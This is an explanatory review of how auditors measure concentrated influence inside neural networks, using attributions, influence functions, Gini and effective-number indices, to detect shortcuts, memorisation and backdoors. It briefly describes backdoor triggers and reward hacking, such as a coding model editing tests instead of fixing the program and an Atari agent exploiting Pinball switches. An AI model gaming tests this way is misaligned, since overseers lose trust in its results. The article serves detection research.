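# Concentrated influence inside AI models as a warning sign of shortcuts, backdoors and reward hacking

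## What concentrated influence is and how it is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Some parts of the input, parts of the network and training examples affect a given output more than others. Concentration of influence is the degree to which a few of these account for most of the measured influence on that output. People who audit AI models care about it because several common faults consist of the model following one simple rule, and a simple rule may depend on only a few parts or examples.

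Suppose two image classifiers both label a photograph "lynx". The first responds to the ear tufts, short tail, spotted coat and leg shape, and no single patch of the picture determines the label. The second was trained on a collection in which most lynx photographs came from one agency, which prints its watermark in the corner, and the watermark alone is enough to produce the label. The two may score equally well on further pictures from that collection. But if someone pastes the watermark onto a photograph of a car, the second classifier may well label it "lynx" too. A map of each pixel's influence on the label would show a broad region for the first classifier and a small bright spot for the second.

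The watermark is a shortcut: a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses the well-known example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model, through its training data or directly in its weights. It changes the model's behaviour when a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training reward or a test without doing what its designers wanted it to measure, as when a coding model edits the tests instead of fixing the program. A model with any of these faults can still pass ordinary tests, so auditors also look at what its decisions depend on.

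### The items that share the influence

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which its layers then revise. Within a layer, a neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. An attention head, a component of the transformer design behind most language models, moves information between tokens. It compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at other positions, and the closer the match, the more information it copies from that position. Attention weights record these proportions. Anyone with access to the model can read them, but a large weight shows only that information moved, not that the output depended on it. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that together carry out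 one behaviour.

Neurons rarely line up with one meaning each. A language model represents more properties than it has separate directions to put them in, as Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, so the properties overlap and a single neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for some property of the input or output. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

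z = σ(xE + b)

x̂ = zD + c

Each column of the matrix E detects one feature, and the function σ sets most of the responses to zero, so z lists the few features active on this input and how strongly each is active. Each row of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b and c are constant offsets, and training pushes x̂ towards the original x.

The measured concentration depends on the item chosen as the unit of analysis. A watermark 20 pixels square covers 400 of the 50,176 pixels in a typical 224-by-224 image, or less than one per cent. Inside the network, a single feature might represent the whole watermark. A concentration figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its unit is stated.

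### Scoring influence

The most direct method is ablation, which means removing or fixing one internal component and rerunning the model to see how the output changes. Liu and Deng ablate an SAE feature by setting its entry in z to zero, which subtracts that feature's contribution from the model's activations and leaves the other components alone. They tested this at eight layers each of the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they drew 100 features whose most strongly promoted output tokens formed a coherent group, such as variants of "freeze". Where they could, they paired each with a feature of similar size that fired at the same position but promoted no such group. Removing a coherent feature changed the logit of its top token (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the paired feature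 changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

Ablation needs a fresh run for every item, which gets expensive when there are millions. Gradient times activation is a cheaper estimate. The gradient ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the output f changes as an activation a changes, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every activation at once. Multiplying the two,

influence of a ≈ a × ∂f/∂a,

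estimates how much the output would fall if a dropped to zero. The estimate is exact if the output is a straight-line function of a. It can fail badly otherwise. Take an output that equals a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a = 3 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although removing a would take the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients fix this by adding up gradient times change along a whole path from a reference input, often a black image, to the real one. In the example, the path from 0 to 3 gives the correct score of 1. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) explains that the method is attractive because the scores of all the input items add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the reference, a property called completeness. It also notes a weakness, that a different reference can produce quite a different explanation. Scores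 like these, which measure how much each item contributed to an output, are called attributions.

Training examples need another method, because they are no longer there to remove when the model runs. The obvious experiment is to leave one example out, retrain and compare, but that takes as many training runs as there are examples. The influence function estimates the result from the finished model. In the form that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) give in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the influence of a training example z on a quantity f is

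I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained model's weights. L(z, θ) is the loss on the training example z, which is high when the model predicts that example badly, and ∇L(z, θ) is the training gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest. f(θ) is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the loss on one test example, and ∇f(θ) is its gradient, called the test gradient. The ᵀ transposes the test gradient from a column into a row, so that the whole product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into a movement, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat.

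The formula comes from giving z a small extra weight ε in training. The best weights then minimise the average loss plus εL(z, θ). The gradient of this sum is zero at the minimum and must stay zero as ε grows, so H times the rate of change of θ, plus ∇L(z, θ), equals zero. The rate of change of θ is therefore −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), and its dot product with the test gradient is I(z), the rate of change of f. With N training examples, adding another copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N, and deleting z changes it by about −I(z)/N. If f is a test loss, z is helpful when I(z) is negative.

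A one-parameter model shows how good the approximation is. The model is the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. H is then 1, and the influence of a new number, 11, on the average is 11 − 3 = 8. The formula predicts that adding 11 will raise the average by 8/4 = 2, while the true rise is 1.6, to 4.6. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and the gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

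Neural networks break two of the assumptions. Their loss usually has many equally good minima, so H may have no inverse, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues replace H with a substitute that can be inverted, which let them apply the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The resulting score approximates how the model would shift if it fitted z a little more closely while staying near its present weights and outputs, rather than the effect of a full retraining. Scores for single examples can also understate the influence of a group, because related examples often act together. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) cites several findings of group effects much larger than the sum of the individual ones.

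### From scores to a concentration index

Each method yields a list of scores, one per item, some positive and some negative. The usual next step is to turn them into shares by dropping the signs and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = |sᵢ| / (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), for instance, calculates each cue's share of influence in a driving scene ten times a second. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. They don't show whether an item counted for or against the decision, so two items with large effects that cancel out look as influential as two that agree.

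Four indices each reduce the shares to one number. One of them, the top-k share, is the sum of the k largest shares, so when k = 1 it is the largest share.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, compares every item with every other. With the shares sorted from smallest (p₁) to largest (pₙ), it is

G = [(2·1 − n − 1)p₁ + (2·2 − n − 1)p₂ + … + (2n − n − 1)pₙ] / n

It equals 0 when all shares are equal and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/n, when one item has everything.

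The effective number answers a more concrete question: how many equally influential items would give the same degree of concentration?

N = 1 / (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

The formula gives a value from 1, when one item holds all the influence, to n, when all n items hold equal influence. It has several names. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls it the inverse Simpson index and uses it to count how many language models use a given SAE feature. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) calls it the participation ratio and uses it to measure how many directions a set of text representations spreads across.

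The L2/L1 ratio is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, divided by the sum of their absolute values. Shares are non-negative and sum to 1, so for them the denominator is 1 and the ratio is √(p₁² + … + pₙ²). Its square, p₁² + … + pₙ², is exactly 1/N, where N is the effective number. Reporting both the effective number and the L2/L1 ratio for the same shares therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one of them.

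In an example sentence of ten tokens, one token holds the top share of 0.82 and the other nine hold 0.02 each. The squares sum to 0.6724 + 9 × 0.0004 = 0.676, so the effective number is 1/0.676 = 1.48 and the L2/L1 ratio is √0.676 = 0.82. The ratio matches the top share to two decimals because the largest share dominates the sum of squares. For the Gini coefficient, the nine small shares have multipliers from −9 to 7, which sum to −9, and the large share has the multiplier 9, so the coefficient is (−9 × 0.02 + 9 × 0.82)/10 = 0.72. The table compares this sentence with three others.

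| Shares | Top share | Effective number | L2/L1 ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.82, nine at 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.48 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Two tokens at 0.41, eight at 0.0225 | 0.41 | 2.94 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Ten tokens at 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Ten tokens at 0.1, ninety at 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

In the last row, adding ninety tokens with no influence raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.90, which is higher than its value for the sentence in which a single token dominates. The other three indices do not change. Whether this is desirable depends on what is being measured. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six properties that they thought a good measure should have. One property, "Babies", is that adding items with a value of zero should raise the score. Another, "Cloning", is that duplicating the whole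 population should leave the score unchanged. Only the Gini coefficient passed all six tests. The L2/L1 ratio fails both of these, as does the effective number, which stays the same when zeros are added and doubles when the population is duplicated.

That failure is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether one token determined the decision, because the effective number is a count of tokens, whatever the length of the text. The Gini coefficient is better suited to comparing models or layers with different numbers of neurons, where what matters is the fraction of neurons that account for most of the influence.

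The study of driving cues uses a version of the effective number based on entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread. This version gives more weight to small shares, and for the sentence with one token at 0.82 it is 2.38 rather than 1.48. An effective number is therefore ambiguous unless its formula is given.

None of these indices depends on which item holds the influence. Swapping the shares of the watermark and the animal's face would leave every value in the table unchanged. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) show in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that scrambling the pixel positions in an image attribution map until it looks like static does not change its Gini coefficient or entropy. One of the six attribution methods they compared had the highest Gini coefficient on five of six networks but was the worst at placing its scores on the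 object in the picture. Errors in the scores themselves also carry over into the index.

### Concentration, fragility and selectivity

Two other properties sound like concentration, and writers sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Fragility is the degree to which an outcome changes when any one item is removed or changed. For example, a classifier might reject loan applications with a risk score above 1. Suppose an application scores 10, with 8.2 coming from one entry and 0.2 from each of nine others. Influence is highly concentrated, with the same shares as in the sentence example above, but deleting the largest entry leaves a score of 1.8, so the application is still rejected. In a check of a ten-character password, every character matters equally and the effective number is 10, yet changing any one character flips the result. Concentration therefore doesn't determine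 fragility, which has to be measured separately with a removal test.

A method can also be fragile regardless of the dataset it is used on. Ordinary least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising the average squared error, has a breakdown point of zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that one sufficiently extreme data point can move the fitted line any distance. This is true even for a dataset in which every point currently has about the same influence. Minimising the median squared error instead raises the breakdown point to 50 per cent.

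Selectivity describes what an item responds to, which is separate from how much the model's output depends on it. A neuron that is active only for pictures of dogs is perfectly selective, but the label "dog" may not depend on it, because later layers may not use its signal or a hundred other neurons may carry the same one. Conversely, the whole network can rely on a neuron that responds a little to every class. Ablations by Liu and Deng show that features with similar activity can differ greatly in influence. The paired features in their test were active at the same position and of similar size, yet ablating those without a coherent group of output tokens shifted the model's entire next-token distribution far less than ablating the others. At layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, the median shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (where 0 means no change), was 0.0005 for the features without such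 a group and 0.38 for those with one.

### When concentration is a bad sign and when it is not

Concentrated influence can be a warning sign because it may mean that a simple rule has overridden evidence that should have counted. The argument is clearest for a backdoor, whose planted rule has to determine the output whatever else the input contains. When the trigger is present, the remaining evidence should hardly matter, and if the trigger is a short phrase, most of the influence should sit on a few tokens. The argument is weaker for shortcuts, since a shortcut may change the output only when the other evidence is closely balanced. With reward hacking, the suspicion is that a score meant to reflect many qualities has come to depend on one that is easy to supply, such as length or a confident tone.

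Concentrated influence is an imperfect sign of a faulty rule, because a faulty rule can rely on a large part of the input and a sound one on a small part. If snow fills half a photograph, a classifier that uses it to recognise wolves will spread influence over thousands of pixels, more than one that relies on the animal's muzzle. Whether 7,341 is even depends only on its last digit, so a model that gave all four digits equal influence would be more worrying than one that used the last digit alone. Similarly, a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

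Many researchers treat concentration as a goal. Erion, Janizek and colleagues, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), added a term to the training loss that rewards a high Gini coefficient, so that the network learns to rely on few inputs. Kazmierczak and colleagues built an image classifier that first scores a picture for named concepts, such as "muzzle" or "licence plate", and then combines these scores through eight internal nodes. They consider it a success when each node uses few concepts. On a set of cats, dogs and cars, their nodes had an average Gini coefficient of 0.92, compared with 0.39 to 0.40 for four competing designs. The classifier was 95 per cent accurate, second only to a rival at 97 per cent.

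In the same experiments, Kazmierczak and colleagues varied one training setting on a task of recognising types of place. Raising the Gini coefficient from 0.38 to 0.83 lowered accuracy by only about two points, from 65.5 to 63.6 per cent, but raising it further to 0.97 lowered accuracy by almost twelve more. Much of the evidence was evidently redundant, so removing it did little harm until the model also lost evidence it needed.

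The researchers also tested what happens when some concepts are misleading. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95 per cent of the training pictures show water birds over water or land birds over land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. A standard model got 46.5 per cent right on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. Removing the background concepts from a trained model, without retraining, raised that to 68.3 per cent, though the figure varied by about ten points between runs. The researchers knew which concepts were spurious from the way the dataset was built, and could not have learned this from any concentration index.

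What counts as a high Gini coefficient also depends on the task. When Kazmierczak and colleagues trained their design to distinguish 5 species of bird, the average coefficient was 0.37. It rose to 0.73 with 20 species and 0.91 with 200, although the architecture was the same and nobody had planted anything. An auditor who set an alarm at 0.8 based on the 5-species task would therefore get a false alarm on the 200-species task simply because it has more species.

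## Networks trained to memorise random labels

In 2018 Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind proposed, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, that heavy reliance on individual units is a general sign of bad learning. They were concerned with memorisation, where a network stores the answer to each training example instead of learning a rule that also works on new ones. Researchers can force a network to memorise by shuffling the labels of its training pictures, so that a photograph of a frog may be labelled "truck" and nothing in a picture predicts its label. A large network can still fit the shuffled labels almost perfectly, so its accuracy on the training pictures looks the same as that of a network that has learned what frogs look like. The team therefore looked for a difference inside the two networks.

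### Removing units at random

The researchers trained three kinds of image classifier: a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). For each kind, they varied the fraction of labels that were shuffled. They then switched off more and more units in random order, by fixing their activations at zero, and measured accuracy on the training set. A unit was one neuron in the digit network and one feature map in the other two. A feature map is the grid of activations that a learned filter produces as it slides across the image.

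Each curve starts near 100 per cent accuracy and falls to chance when no units remain. Accuracy fell sooner in the networks that had learned shuffled labels, although a larger shuffled fraction did not always mean an earlier fall. The team also added random noise to every unit at once in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which reduced accuracy more in the memorising ones.

Developers don't normally shuffle labels, so the team also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with its correct labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five that did best on new pictures kept more of their accuracy under removal than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the team measured the area under each removal curve, which is larger when a network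 keeps more of its accuracy. The area's rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. When the team used the area alone to choose a setting from random subsets of 48, the resulting network was on average about one percentage point less accurate than the best available. A developer with few labelled pictures could in principle use the curve in place of a test set.

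### Why the curve does not measure concentration

Morcos and colleagues measured a property they called "reliance on single directions", where a direction is one unit's activation or a weighted combination of several. They explain that a network that memorises has to store something separate for each example, while a rule is compact, so the memorising network uses more of its capacity and more directions. Removing directions at random is then more likely to remove something it needs. On this explanation, the memorising network depends on many directions, although the name suggests that it depends on a few units.

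A network whose influence is concentrated in a few units can withstand the random loss of units better than one whose influence is spread more widely. Suppose two networks have 100 units each, one depends on 2 of its units and the other on 40, and losing any unit it depends on ruins either network. If 10 units are switched off at random, the first network is unharmed 81 per cent of the time and the second less than 1 per cent of the time.

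Random removal therefore tests fragility, and extra copies of the same information can change the result. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, encourages a network to keep such copies. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The memorising networks lost little accuracy until about the same share of their units had been removed, then lost it much faster than networks trained on correct labels. The team interprets this to mean that a memorising network makes just enough copies to withstand the dropout used in training. Batch normalisation, a common method that rescales activations during training, made networks consistently more robust to removal. An auditor comparing a network that uses it with one that doesn't would partly be measuring the effect of batch normalisation.

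### Compressing activations to a few directions

A more direct way to measure concentration is to keep only a few directions and see whether the network still works. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) did this in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*. Neurons in a ReLU network output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If all the pictures of frogs switch on the same neurons in a layer, a few patterns of activation can describe them all. The description needs more patterns if the network has memorised each picture separately, because pictures with the same label may then switch on quite different neurons.

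The method takes a batch of pictures with the same label and puts a layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each picture (or each position within it) and a column for each unit. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close as possible to A:

A ≈ UV

Each of V's k rows is a pattern of activation across the units, and U gives the amount of each pattern in each picture. In non-negative matrix factorisation, the version that worked best, no entry in U or V may be negative, so patterns can add to one another but never cancel. Principal component analysis (PCA) also factorises A but allows negative entries. For a range of values of k, the researchers replaced A with UV, ran the rest of the network and counted the correct answers.

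In tests on the deep layers of 11-layer CIFAR-10 networks, the networks trained on correct labels kept their accuracy at smaller values of k than the memorising ones. The difference was much smaller in the early layers, except for networks trained on entirely random labels. Across 96 networks trained on correct labels with varied settings, the area under the factorisation curve also correlated with error on new pictures, at −0.82. The correlation was −0.61 for random removal and between those two values for PCA.

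Collins and colleagues then did the reverse, subtracting the k leading patterns and passing on only the remainder, A − UV. This time, performance fell most in the networks trained on correct labels. Collins and colleagues point out that this contradicts the view that networks which generalise are robust to the loss of single directions, because such networks are robust to random losses but vulnerable to the loss of a few particular directions. Both results are expected from the calculation above if a general rule occupies few directions and memorised answers occupy many.

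By this measure, the healthy network is more concentrated. The factorisation picks patterns that account for much of the activation, and these may not influence the output, but the two experiments measured the effect on the output directly. The result applies to one class at a time. When a batch contained pictures from several classes, the networks needed more directions to keep the classes apart.

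Later work on weights supports this. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) measured the smallest fraction of its weights that a network can keep without a worse training loss. This fraction predicted performance on new images across a large set of CIFAR-10 networks.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, went further and removed memorised labels from a trained model. The model was a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same general design as a language model, and 10 per cent of its ImageNet training pictures had random labels. They sorted directions in its weights by how sharply the loss curves along them, averaged over many pictures, and in two layers kept only the most sharply curved directions. The share of mislabelled pictures given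 their memorised label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the share given their true label rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Their explanation is that each memorised picture has its own sharply curved directions, which look flat when averaged over many pictures, while directions that many pictures use stay sharply curved.

The same kind of edit nearly stopped a language model with 7 billion parameters from reciting memorised passages, but it also reduced the model's arithmetic scores to between 66 and 74 per cent of their original level. Scores on logical reasoning barely changed. Some useful abilities apparently depend on directions that few inputs share.

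### Single units and single classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide a unit's importance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time from normally trained networks, including one that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered that network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

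They also searched for the set of units whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five such units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random made almost no difference. These networks had no shuffled labels or planted triggers, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a class depended on a handful of units would raise it for many classes in an ordinary classifier.

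These results also help explain why a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the harm done by removing it. Morcos and colleagues scored selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the rest, so that 0 means no preference and 1 means it responds to only one class. The rank correlation between this score and the harm was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units did less harm. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units did more harm to whichever class suffered most.

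Removing units is also a weak test here because if several units carry the same information, removing one of them has little effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by adding a term to the loss that changed selectivity during training. In a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. These results are good evidence that networks can do without highly selective units, but they do not show how many units a decision depends on.

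### One memorised answer at a time

The comparison so far has been between a network that memorises and one that does not. Most real networks memorise some answers and not others, and an auditor may want to know which ones are memorised. Concentrated influence is a better warning sign for this purpose than for telling whole networks apart.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. For each of 2,000 training pictures, half of them mislabelled, they removed the units most important for that picture one by one until the network's answer changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. As a detector of wrong labels, this count had an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random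 good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing method, based on how quickly the network forgets an example in later training, scored 0.93.

So a memorised answer can depend on a few units even though a network that has memorised many answers depends on many, because each answer may have its own few. But the gap between 5.1 and 15.7 may exaggerate the difference. The search avoided units that mattered to other pictures, and most of the units behind a correctly labelled frog probably also matter to other frog pictures, so the search would tend to avoid them. The test also counts removals until the answer flips, so an answer with only a narrow lead will look concentrated whether or not it is.

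The team also forced memorisation into chosen units by reserving them for particular examples during training. Switching these units off after training cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised test accuracy from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell by 9 points, mostly on ambiguous or unusual ones that a network has to memorise to get right.

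### Memorised errors in small language models

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found no such separate store in small transformers trained from scratch on data with wrong answers in about 5 per cent of the examples. One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer this, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall whom Drew has a crush on.

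At first, the models gave the right answers even to training questions with wrong labels. They later learned the wrong answers but still computed the right ones internally. In the addition model, decoding the activations at the third of four layers gave the correct leading digit for about half of the mislabelled sums. By the last layer, the memorised digit had replaced it.

The memorised answers also depended on the steps of ordinary reasoning. When the researchers erased the identity of Adam's mentor from the activations, the model became less likely to give the memorised wrong answer to the question about Adam, although it could in principle have stored that answer without working out who the mentor was. The circuit for correct answers appeared to lie within the larger circuit for memorised ones. Removing important attention heads from the question-answering model harmed correct answers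 more than memorised ones, which suggests that the memories were spread over more of the input.

In the addition model, the team traced the memorised errors to small exceptions in the behaviour of neurons that already helped with addition. For the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most influential neuron had an activation of 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 after it, while its responses to other sums changed little in pattern. In a model like this, a search for the units behind the errors would find the units that do the adding. These are small models trained on artificial tasks, and larger ones may behave differently.

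In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) show that whether influence looks concentrated can depend on the unit of analysis. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, with up to 80 per cent of the training labels wrong. Each neuron's weights follow a wave pattern across the numbers. Keeping only the strongest frequency in every neuron brought accuracy on new sums close to 100 per cent, while the remaining frequencies held most of the memorised errors. Keeping only the best neurons helped much less. The rule was concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over many neurons, so an auditor who counted neurons would have missed the concentration.

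### What survives of the 2018 claim

The correlation between the removal curve and performance on new data has held up. Collins and colleagues also found it in their own networks, though it was weaker, and *AL2* (2020) used the area under the curve to compare training methods. But the evidence does not support interpreting the curve as a measure of concentration. A network that fails the removal test probably depends on too many things, and work on compression and pruning suggests that good learning often makes a network more concentrated.

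Memorising random labels also differs from the faults that auditors mostly worry about, such as shortcuts and backdoors, which are rules that work on inputs the network has never seen. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that fit the same random labels from different starting weights agree on the training pictures but differ substantially on new ones, so they have no common rule to carry over. Morcos and colleagues drew their training and test pictures from the same source, and a classifier that relies on the watermark in the corner scores well on such a test. If its rule occupies only a few directions, random removal will usually miss them, and its curve may look as good as that of a classifier that has learned to recognise a lynx.

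## Image and text classifiers that rely on a single cue

Random removal can miss a shortcut, so researchers usually look for one by checking which parts of the input a decision depends on. The best-known shortcut found this way is a copyright tag on photographs of horses.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches. Both scored well on test photographs, including those of horses.

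To explain individual decisions, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and assigns each pixel a share of it. The neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered its "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's score, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

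Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so the team also grouped similar ones automatically. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding scenery. Only some of its "horse" decisions were concentrated on the tag, and an average over all the horse images would have obscured this.

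Grouping also showed that the neural network had learned to treat padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square images, so the team had padded the others at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* repeats the horse analysis with current tools.

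Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that played Atari games. In Pinball, the heatmaps narrowed to a few high-scoring switches and stopped highlighting the flippers, because the network had learned to exploit the game by nudging the table so that the ball rolled over a switch indefinitely. The heatmaps narrowed in Breakout too, to the corners of the playing field, as the network learned to dig tunnels there, an efficient strategy that human players also use.

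### Why training favours a dominant cue

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* offers a mathematical explanation of why a network prefers the cue that most of its training examples share. In this paper, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The kernel is large when a training step on x′ also changes the output on x. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set that training can change independently of one another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. If the loss is the squared error, the error along pattern i then shrinks as

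errorᵢ(t) = errorᵢ(0) × e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate, t is time and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

The researchers worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network, which has no activation functions, on data that fall into clusters. Cluster k contains a fraction πₖ of the examples and its centre lies at a distance mₖ from zero. Let s be the average variance of the examples around their centres in any one direction. If the centres lie at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for cluster k and the size of its weight in the trained network are

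λₖ = s + πₖmₖ²

|wₖ| = πₖmₖ / (s + πₖmₖ²)

Suppose 95 per cent of the examples belong to a cluster with the shortcut and 5 per cent to a cluster without it. Both centres lie at distance 1, and s is 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the shortcut's direction seven times as fast. The final weights are 0.90 and 0.33, so the shortcut still dominates after training. If s were 0.001, the final weights would be nearly equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. The imbalance therefore has a lasting effect only if examples vary within their clusters, as real ones do.

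Earlier work had mainly attributed the preference for shortcuts to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which rewards a network for pushing examples ever further from the boundary between classes. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large outputs removes this incentive but leaves the linear network with the same relative weights as squared-error training, so the preference for the shortcut remains.

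The theory covers linear networks, but experiments with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, agreed with it. On pictures of birds and faces, labels that followed the shortcut aligned better with the kernel's leading eigenvectors than the true labels did. Lim and colleagues found these labels by inspecting the network's predictions, not by measuring alignment.

Another test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner that ranged from 1 to 49 pixels in size. The larger the patch, the better its label aligned with the leading eigenvectors. This is a problem for an auditor who measures how concentrated influence is across pixels, because a stronger shortcut may spread its influence over more pixels.

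### Comparing attribution maps across models

Some cues are invisible to people. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for such cases called OSCAR. It compares the model under audit with a reference model that learned the same task from data balanced by sex, and with a model that predicts sex.

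OSCAR divides each image's attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how similarly the audited model and the sex model rank regions after subtracting what the reference model's ranks predict. A high value means the audited model differs from the reference in the regions that matter for predicting sex.

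The team built strong shortcuts into three tasks: recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The skewed training set of faces, for example, had 4,975 pictures each of blond women and of men who were not blond, but only 25 each of blond men and of women who were not blond. Partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across tasks, networks and ways of dividing the images, and fell as the team added counterexamples.

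A simpler test could not detect this change. Achara and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict sex from the hair-colour models' internal activations. Its AUROC was 0.98 for the skewed model and 0.97 for the balanced one, so both models represented sex about equally well, whether or not they relied on it to predict hair colour.

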